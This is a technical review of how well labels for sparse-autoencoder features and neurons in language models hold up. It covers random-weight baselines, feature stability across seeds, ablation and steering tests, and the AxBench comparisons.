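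Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. Anyone who labels an SAE feature faces the same choices. In November, the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

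Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by studying what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure how many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to two very different prompts but contributes the same name in both. They found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer models about as well as trained methods.

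Even if each neuron were readable, there might be too many to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

The neuron findings weaken one of the original reasons for training a dictionary, which was that individual neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. Neurons also come with the model, so they don't require choosing a dictionary size or seed. But clear neurons don't make SAE features wrong or change the quality of the features' labels. Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, and neurons supply only part of what it contains.

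Superposition could occur even if every neuron represented a single concept, because the residual stream could still represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition and neuron polysemanticity as separate ideas.

The findings may matter more for judging features that seem to have no pattern. Like a neuron, an SAE feature adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations. The experts who used DECODE judged features by the passages that activate them, and Kim and colleagues say that features best described by their output may need their own category. Some of the roughly 7,000 features in Noisy Activation could therefore be like the "John" neuron, activated by passages that have nothing in common except the word the feature promotes.

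## Whether a good score shows that the model uses the feature

Researchers replaced all the weights in a copy of the language model Pythia-6.9B with random numbers, so this copy had learned nothing. Yet in the three strongest passages for one of its features, the feature is active only on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label, which begins "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", is poor, but anyone could write a better one.

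A feature can therefore be easy to label even if the model didn't learn it, let alone use it. Researchers test whether a high score is evidence of learning by comparing it with the scores of features that can't reflect learning. Chen ran a similar check on the scorer by testing a rule that ignores the label.

Suppose 70% of a trained model's features and 60% of a random model's features score above 0.8. If someone picks a feature from one of the two models without saying which, a score above 0.8 multiplies the odds that it came from the trained one by 70/60, or about 1.2. The score is therefore very weak evidence that the feature came from the trained model, even though 0.8 sounds good.

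### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix
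- a similar copy that kept the trained matrices for input and output tokens
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each input token's vector

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and did the fuzzing test. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores and explained variance showed a similar pattern. In two of the smaller models, training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference to the results.

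The noise control shows that the procedure doesn't give high scores to everything. It also makes it less likely that the scorer was relying on the placement of the marks, the flaw that Chen found in fuzzing, since that clue should have raised the control's scores too. In the random models, unlike in the control, a given word always enters the model as the same vector.

### How patterns in text survive random weights

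Text is sparse before any model processes it, because each word or topic appears in only a small share of passages. Heap and colleagues show why a random matrix preserves this. Suppose a vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so the same few entries are active at the same strengths.

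In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vector (1.2, 1.6) was the direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2. An arbitrary matrix, with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), turns the direction into (0.4, 1.4) and the vector into (0.8, 2.8), so the vector is still twice the direction. An SAE trained on the new vectors could find a feature that is active on exactly the same text as before.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small untrained networks. The outputs still looked sparse, judging by how well an SAE could reconstruct them with few active features. This was true to some extent even when the inputs were pure noise, so random networks may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in language models.

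An SAE can correctly find a feature for "Stark" in a random model, because the word is in the text and the model's vectors carry it. But the feature is evidence only about the text, not about what a model learns from it.

### Features that respond to more than one word

If random models mostly yield features for single words, then features for broader patterns should be more common in trained ones. Heap and colleagues measured this by computing how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the feature's total activation, across its top passages, that falls on token $t$. The spread is the entropy

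$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. The rise in the trained models fits the results in *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which reports that among 3.5 million features from five models, those for a single word and its variants are concentrated in the first layer.

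High entropy alone proves little, because the noise control, whose features were active on all sorts of tokens with no pattern, had the highest entropy of all. High entropy together with a high score is more informative. In the random models, scores fell as entropy rose, so the labels worked mainly for features that respond to one or a few words. Trained models also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels, a difference that the average score does not show.

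Features from trained models can be unimpressive too, judging by the examples that Heap and colleagues print. They show three randomly sampled features from the trained 6.9B model. In their top passages, one responds to "Security" and another mostly to "Development". The third is active on a mixture of code and symbols, and its label is a long list of punctuation and grammar.

Several people replied to an early version of the study in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One pointed out that the sampled features from the random model all responded to single tokens, the easiest kind for a language model to label and predict. Another blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that features from random models would be much worse. The entropy results support both replies. The replies don't really contradict Heap and colleagues, who say that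 SAEs may well capture more in trained models and that the average score does not show it.

### The earlier result for a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared their one-layer model with a copy that had shuffled weights, and they concluded that training creates richer structure. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case where automatic scores did differ between the trained and shuffled models. They suggest that the model's small size may be the reason, since the random versions of their own smallest model also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed in larger models.

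In the one-layer study, when Claude predicted activations from labels, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. More of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, and they did so more consistently, even at weak activations, which made them very easy to predict. Among the remaining features, those of the trained model scored higher.

The clear gap between the trained and shuffled models came from human ratings and a test of promoted tokens. In that test, Claude used a feature's label to judge which tokens the feature should make more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and 50% for the shuffled model's, the level expected from guessing. Shuffling destroys any match between the text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes, so a label based on one doesn't help predict the other. This probably explains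 the difference between the two studies better than model size does, and it means that their findings largely agree. Scores based only on activations can be high even for a random model, but agreement between a feature's input and output is much less likely to arise by chance.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and made part of the SAE random instead. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

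- In the frozen decoder, every feature direction keeps its random starting value. Only the encoder and the constants can learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random. The SAE can learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing ordinary training. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points.

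Most of the results are for SAEs with 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For the label score, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features of each SAE and then tried to tell 50 passages where a feature was active from 50 random passages where it was not. Probing picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and uses it as a classifier. Causal editing replaces feature values at one word with those from another. If the values for "Tokyo" replace those for "Paris", a good edit makes the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language its people speak.

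Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the full results for BatchTopK SAEs show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
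| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but does worse on probing. So on each test, some partly random SAE does about as well as the trained one, but no single baseline does well on all the tests.

### How close the scores are

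Some of these gaps are too small for the tests to detect reliably. Chanin calculates that two single runs of this kind of probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to mean much, and the best baseline is only 0.03 behind the trained SAE. For label scores, the threshold is 0.016 with 1,000 features. With 200 features, the noise should be about √5 times as large, which raises the threshold to roughly 0.036, again more than the gap of 0.03. The tests therefore don't show whether the trained SAE is better than the baseline or only equally good.

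Across all the models, layers and baselines, Korznikov and colleagues found the trained SAE significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It explained more variance in all 30. These counts are weak evidence, because each comparison used only three seeds and some of the baselines were very weak. Still, the claim that random baselines generally match trained SAEs is overstated.

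On the other two layers tested, the editing test could also hardly distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. The result for layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because the scores there are well above 0.5.

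### What the baselines could still learn

In the frozen and soft-frozen decoders, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active. Its input is the vectors of a trained language model, so if a feature is reliably active on words expressing kindness, those vectors carry this information, even if the feature's own direction is random. The label may accurately describe the text that activates the feature, but it can't support any claim about the direction, because there is no reason to expect that direction to promote related tokens.

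Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to choose a few useful directions from a very large random set, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. If so, readable patterns are not so surprising, because similar passages have similar vectors and the encoder would tend to choose the same random directions for them.

The frozen encoder is the harder test for labels, and its features were much less readable. Only about 30% had a label score above 0.7. The fact that some scored this high is consistent with the BERT study, where annotators found patterns in the sentences furthest along random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which used features to study predictions about clinical trials, also found that SAE features did better than a random dictionary with the same number of active units per token.

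The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. With a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, a direction of length 1 can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_{\text{start}} + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to the start, and training is free to choose it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to any given concept, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Training can raise that to about 0.6.

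Korznikov and colleagues call the adjustments "vanishingly small" and calculate that the chance that any starting direction can reach a given concept is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match between a feature and the concept's direction, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a good edit, especially if several features contribute.

However, they also tried tighter limits. When each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a concept at right angles to that starting direction. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. The freedom to tilt the directions therefore explains only part of the baseline's success.

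### Known directions and real ones

The synthetic test in the same study avoids this problem because the true directions are known. Only TopK recovered more than a tenth of them, although all four designs reconstructed the data about equally well. The wrong directions can still reconstruct data well because they can be combined to approximate it, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be combined to give (0.6, 0.8) in the two-dimensional example.

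Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for such alternatives. But this doesn't make TopK a safe choice for real models, because on Gemma's activations, partly random versions competed with the trained one about as well for TopK as for the other designs. The researchers conclude that TopK's advantage was probably an artefact of the simple data.

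Chanin's synthetic tests are somewhat more encouraging about probing. They use 16,384 known directions, many arranged in hierarchies so that a specific feature appears only when a more general one does. Across 35 trained SAEs and a few deliberately damaged ones, the single-feature probing score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. The correlation was 0.01, as it should be, when the test used rare directions that the SAE was too small to learn.

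Probing can therefore help to rank SAEs, but a high score doesn't mean that an SAE found the right directions. With 16 features per probe, the probes were over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, while the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't test label scores this way because the synthetic data contains no text to label.

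Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each test separately. These comparisons would make a claim about a dictionary more credible, but readers still couldn't tell from them which of its features are real.

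### Features that come back

Researchers can measure whether each feature appears again when training starts from different random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

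On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features were stable, appearing in nearly every run, while a smaller group were unstable and appeared in almost none. Few fell in between. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, whose labels more often mentioned phrases or broader meanings. GPT-5 could identify a feature's group from its label alone with 88% accuracy.

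Stable features also had higher detection scores, and 4.5 times as many of them had perfect scores. So within one trained model, a high label score seems to give some information about a feature, even though it can't show that the model was trained.

The stable features mattered more to the model's predictions too. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, but removing the stable ones still made the predictions far worse. Taken together, the unstable features cover much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise, but the SAEs seem to divide that region up differently each time.

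This is more direct evidence of use than any label score, but it applies to large groups of features. Tests of a whole dictionary have a similar limit. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a guarantee about how well a model predicts text by measuring its performance with an SAE's reconstruction in place, and treats the interpretability of individual features as a separate question. A stable feature could still have a wrong label, or contribute very little to the model's output on the passages where someone reads it.

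## Testing a label by changing the model's activations

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They then switched off the active features one at a time to see which ones the model needed in order to prefer "Sacramento" to "Albany". A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects, although it was only the 70th most active feature on the prompt. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten with the largest effects.

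The paper calls the example somewhat cherry-picked. But on this prompt and another about someone who wants to be alone, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of switching it off was only 0.12.

A label written from activating text describes when a feature is active, but not necessarily what the feature does. A feature could respond reliably to something and have no function. To find out what a feature does, a researcher has to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

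### Removing a feature and adding one

Let $x$ be the activation vector, $z_i$ the feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction. Removing the feature, called ablation, means subtracting its contribution:

$$x' = x - z_i\,d_i$$

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,m_i\,d_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the feature's highest activation in some sample of text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Templeton and colleagues use a variant called clamping, which fixes the activation at a chosen value $c$:

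$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

With $c = 0$, clamping is the same as ablation.

In the two-dimensional example, the vector was (1.2, 1.6) and the third feature had an activation of 1.9. Ablation subtracts (1.14, 1.52) and leaves (0.06, 0.08). If the feature's highest activation is 3, clamping the feature to ten times that value, 30, gives (18.06, 24.08), a vector 15 times as long as the original.

All three formulas keep the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against replacing the whole vector with an edited reconstruction, because the result mixes the effect of the edit with the reconstruction error.

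Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature in text where the feature is active. Steering usually adds the feature's direction to the model's activations on text where the feature is inactive, and tests how this can change the output. Steering can change the output even if ablation doesn't, for example when several features carry the same information, so that removing one leaves the information available from the others.

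Ablating every active feature takes one run of the model per feature, so researchers often estimate the effect first. If $g$ is the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over another, taken with respect to $x$, then ablation changes that preference by about

$$-z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

On the two prompts above, this estimate had a correlation of about 0.81 with the real effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared gradient estimates with predictions from linear probes, which learn how features' activations vary with a behaviour. Where ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probes in 17 to 35%, which is worse than chance. A feature that is active whenever a behaviour occurs may therefore make that behaviour less likely.

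### Results for and against a label

Feature 26625 of Llama Scope has a label about user interfaces, but the tokens it promotes are about examples. If steering with it made a text about bird migration start mentioning menus and buttons, that would support the label as a description of the feature's effect. If the text instead kept repeating "for example", the label would describe at most the text that activates the feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes such a label as naming "an activation regime rather than a causal axis".

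Before a steering test, it helps to decide whether the label is meant to describe only the text that activates the feature or also the feature's effect on the model's output. A label meant to describe only the text can still be correct if the steering test fails.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that several features can often influence the same behaviour. Even successful steering therefore can't show on its own which of them the model normally uses. The researchers also object that many interventions change several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

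If changing a feature seems to have no effect, the researcher may be measuring the wrong thing. Liu and Deng ablated features whose weights suggested that they direct the next layer's attention. Ablating those that affect what a token looks for typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating matched comparison features. Measuring only the next-token scores could have missed this. The researcher may also have the sign wrong. In a toy model tested for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), steering in the wrong direction had exactly zero effect.

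### Controls and strength

Any large enough change to the activations will alter the output somehow, so a steering test needs comparisons.

| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| a random direction of the same length | any change of this size would do it |
| another feature at the same strength | any feature direction would do it |
| a direction that disrupts unrelated prompts equally | the model is just generally disturbed |
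| several strengths | the effect appears only when the model breaks down |

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives an example of a clean result, though with steering vectors computed from contrasting examples rather than SAE features. The vectors moved the model towards the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average. The average was near zero for random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled examples, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did.

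*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* evaluates an ablation by dividing its effect on the intended target by its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the ablation did general damage. Comparing with a partly random SAE is also useful, because Korznikov and colleagues found one that matched a trained SAE on causal editing.

Two changes to a model's activations can be "the same size" in more than one sense. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) distinguishes between matching the total change over a passage and matching it at every token. The same change can also have different relative effects on different tokens. In the Qwen model used for *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, activation vectors had an average length of 1,577 on the prompt and about 840 on the tokens the model generated. Adding a vector of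 length 1,000 at right angles to vectors of these lengths makes the prompt vector about 18% longer and the generated-token vector about 55% longer.

Steering too hard can make a label look better or worse than it is. Templeton and colleagues mostly used strengths between −10 and 10 times a feature's highest activation. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. If that token fits the label, the output can be mistaken for evidence that the label is right. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Steering LLMs?* for a feature they labelled "training". Asked to draw a house from text characters, the model drew it largely out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. The word is relevant to the label, but the drawing is weak evidence of the feature's role in ordinary text. An effect that is already visible at low strength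 and grows steadily as the strength increases is much better evidence.

### Early tests on neurons

GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons did badly in tests of this kind. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

They first checked the labels against new sentences. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted 50% of the phrases on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not to "Thursday".

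They then tested whether neurons with related labels carried the concept in question. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers replaced the chosen neurons' values with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. (This is the same kind of swap as the later causal-editing test with Paris and Tokyo.)

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring their activity on the relevant tokens did far better than either, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the labels mostly didn't identify them. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that could change the answer by itself. They tested an old model and an early labelling method, but the result showed that a label can score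 highly even if the neuron it describes lacks the expected causal effect.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known positive result comes from the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They had interpreted the feature using only text that activates it, and then clamped it in conversations where it was inactive, so the results could have contradicted their label.

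Their feature for errors in code passed a similar test in both directions. Clamping it high made the model produce a false error message for a correct program, and clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the fault.

These results are convincing for these features, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature was among those the team picked for their straightforward interpretations, and the team doesn't report how many others it tried to steer without success. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review, criticizes "cherry-picked proofs of concept". The team's comparison with simpler steering vectors has a similar problem. The features did better in five cases and about equally well in two, but the team had chosen all seven because steering with the feature already worked.

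One success shows only that the share of features that would pass the test isn't zero. If 20 randomly chosen features all passed, we could be 95% confident that at least 86% of the dictionary would pass.

Interesting results usually required setting the feature to values outside the range the team had observed in real text. They suspect this is because related features normally act together, while steering changes only one. The test is therefore better evidence of what the direction can do when amplified than of what it does when someone merely mentions San Francisco.

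Anthropic later tested 29 features related to social biases and got mixed results. Steering worked within a limited range of strengths, which it calls the "sweet spot". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites this work as evidence that features can have effects that their activating text doesn't predict.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger test with 500 labels from Neuronpedia for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it towards the concept in a label. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

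$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the best one, and tested it on five other instructions.

They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in text, measured by AUC. These are averages over two layers of each model:

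| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average vectors with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with that label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

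The SAE features steered the model worse than a simple difference of averages, but better than several other methods, including linear probes. The detection results arguably cast more doubt on the labels, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, far above the features that were supposed to represent these concepts.

Using labelled examples to choose a better-matching feature almost closed the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. Linear probes were also excellent at detection and poor at steering. Evidently, how well a direction detects a concept is a poor predictor of how well it makes the model produce that concept.

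Wu and colleagues blame the labels for at least part of the poor result, because automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. A feature with an accurate label can also get a low steering score, because the score measures whether the feature is useful. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with a feature they labelled "China", the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave the answer full marks for the concept, which supports the label, but none for following the instruction, so the overall score was zero.

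### The reply from May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs, and they label features differently. They take posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users have tagged each post with topics such as "baseball", and measure how well each feature's activity predicts each tag. They discard rare tags, and features with a low output score, a measure of steering ability from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They then keep the 50 best matches and choose a steering strength for each.

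On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums came close to the LoRA result from AxBench. Prompting was still better.

A hundred random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly in this set-up as in AxBench, so the new procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement. Steering introduced the named concept almost as well as a prompt did when features had the new labels, but fell much further short of prompting when they had Neuronpedia labels. Typical Neuronpedia labels are therefore a poor guide to what amplifying a feature does.

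However, part of the gain came from choosing better features, since the selected features steered better than random ones even when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels. The 50 matches are also weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, which has 131,072 features.

Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made little difference. Agreement with a topic was enough to find features that could produce it. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where labelled examples improved only detection. The results may differ because AxBench needed a feature for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop every topic that had no good match.

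The judge also made mistakes. When a feature for ornithology was amplified, the model described Walt Disney as a plain, awkward bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave this description a score of zero for the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope features. So if steering with feature 26625 produced no text about interfaces, that would be rather weak evidence against its label.

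### Interpretability scores and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with better label scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's labels with SAEBench's detection test and its steering with AxBench's method.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. τ was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear correlation among those with 520 or more active features per token.

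The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by about 52% on average over selection by the output score. Among the features selected this way, label scores were no longer linked to steering performance.

A label's score is a poor guide for choosing features to steer with, though this doesn't mean that readable features steer badly. Label scores are noisy, and keeping only features with strong effects leaves less variation to explain, so some weakening was likely.

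### Features read from their weights

In work first posted in January 2026, Liu and Deng interpret a feature from its weights alone and then test the interpretation by ablation. On average across layers, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promoted coherent sets of tokens by their criteria. A language model that judged the token lists without seeing how they had been classified mostly agreed with their classification (Cohen's kappa of 0.83).

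In their tests on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ablating such a feature affected its top token more than ablating its matched comparison feature did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is a much better result than labels from activating text get in steering tests, but the claim is also narrower, since it concerns one token on the passage where the feature is strongest.

Promoted tokens don't provide a label for the other three quarters of the Gemma features. Some of those features affect attention instead, and a phrase such as "makes later tokens attend here" would describe them better than any topic.

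### Relying on a label in use

A feature can be a useful detector without having a causal effect, but it must be reliable on new text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE features sometimes beat ordinary ones on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also got a negative result in 2025 when they used SAEs to detect harmful intent in different kinds of prompts from those in the training examples.

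Neither result shows that any particular label is wrong. But because of absorption, a feature labelled "harmful intent" can fail to activate on some prompts that do show harmful intent. Anyone who wants to use the feature as a filter should test it on labelled prompts like those the filter will receive, and compare it with an ordinary probe trained for the same job.
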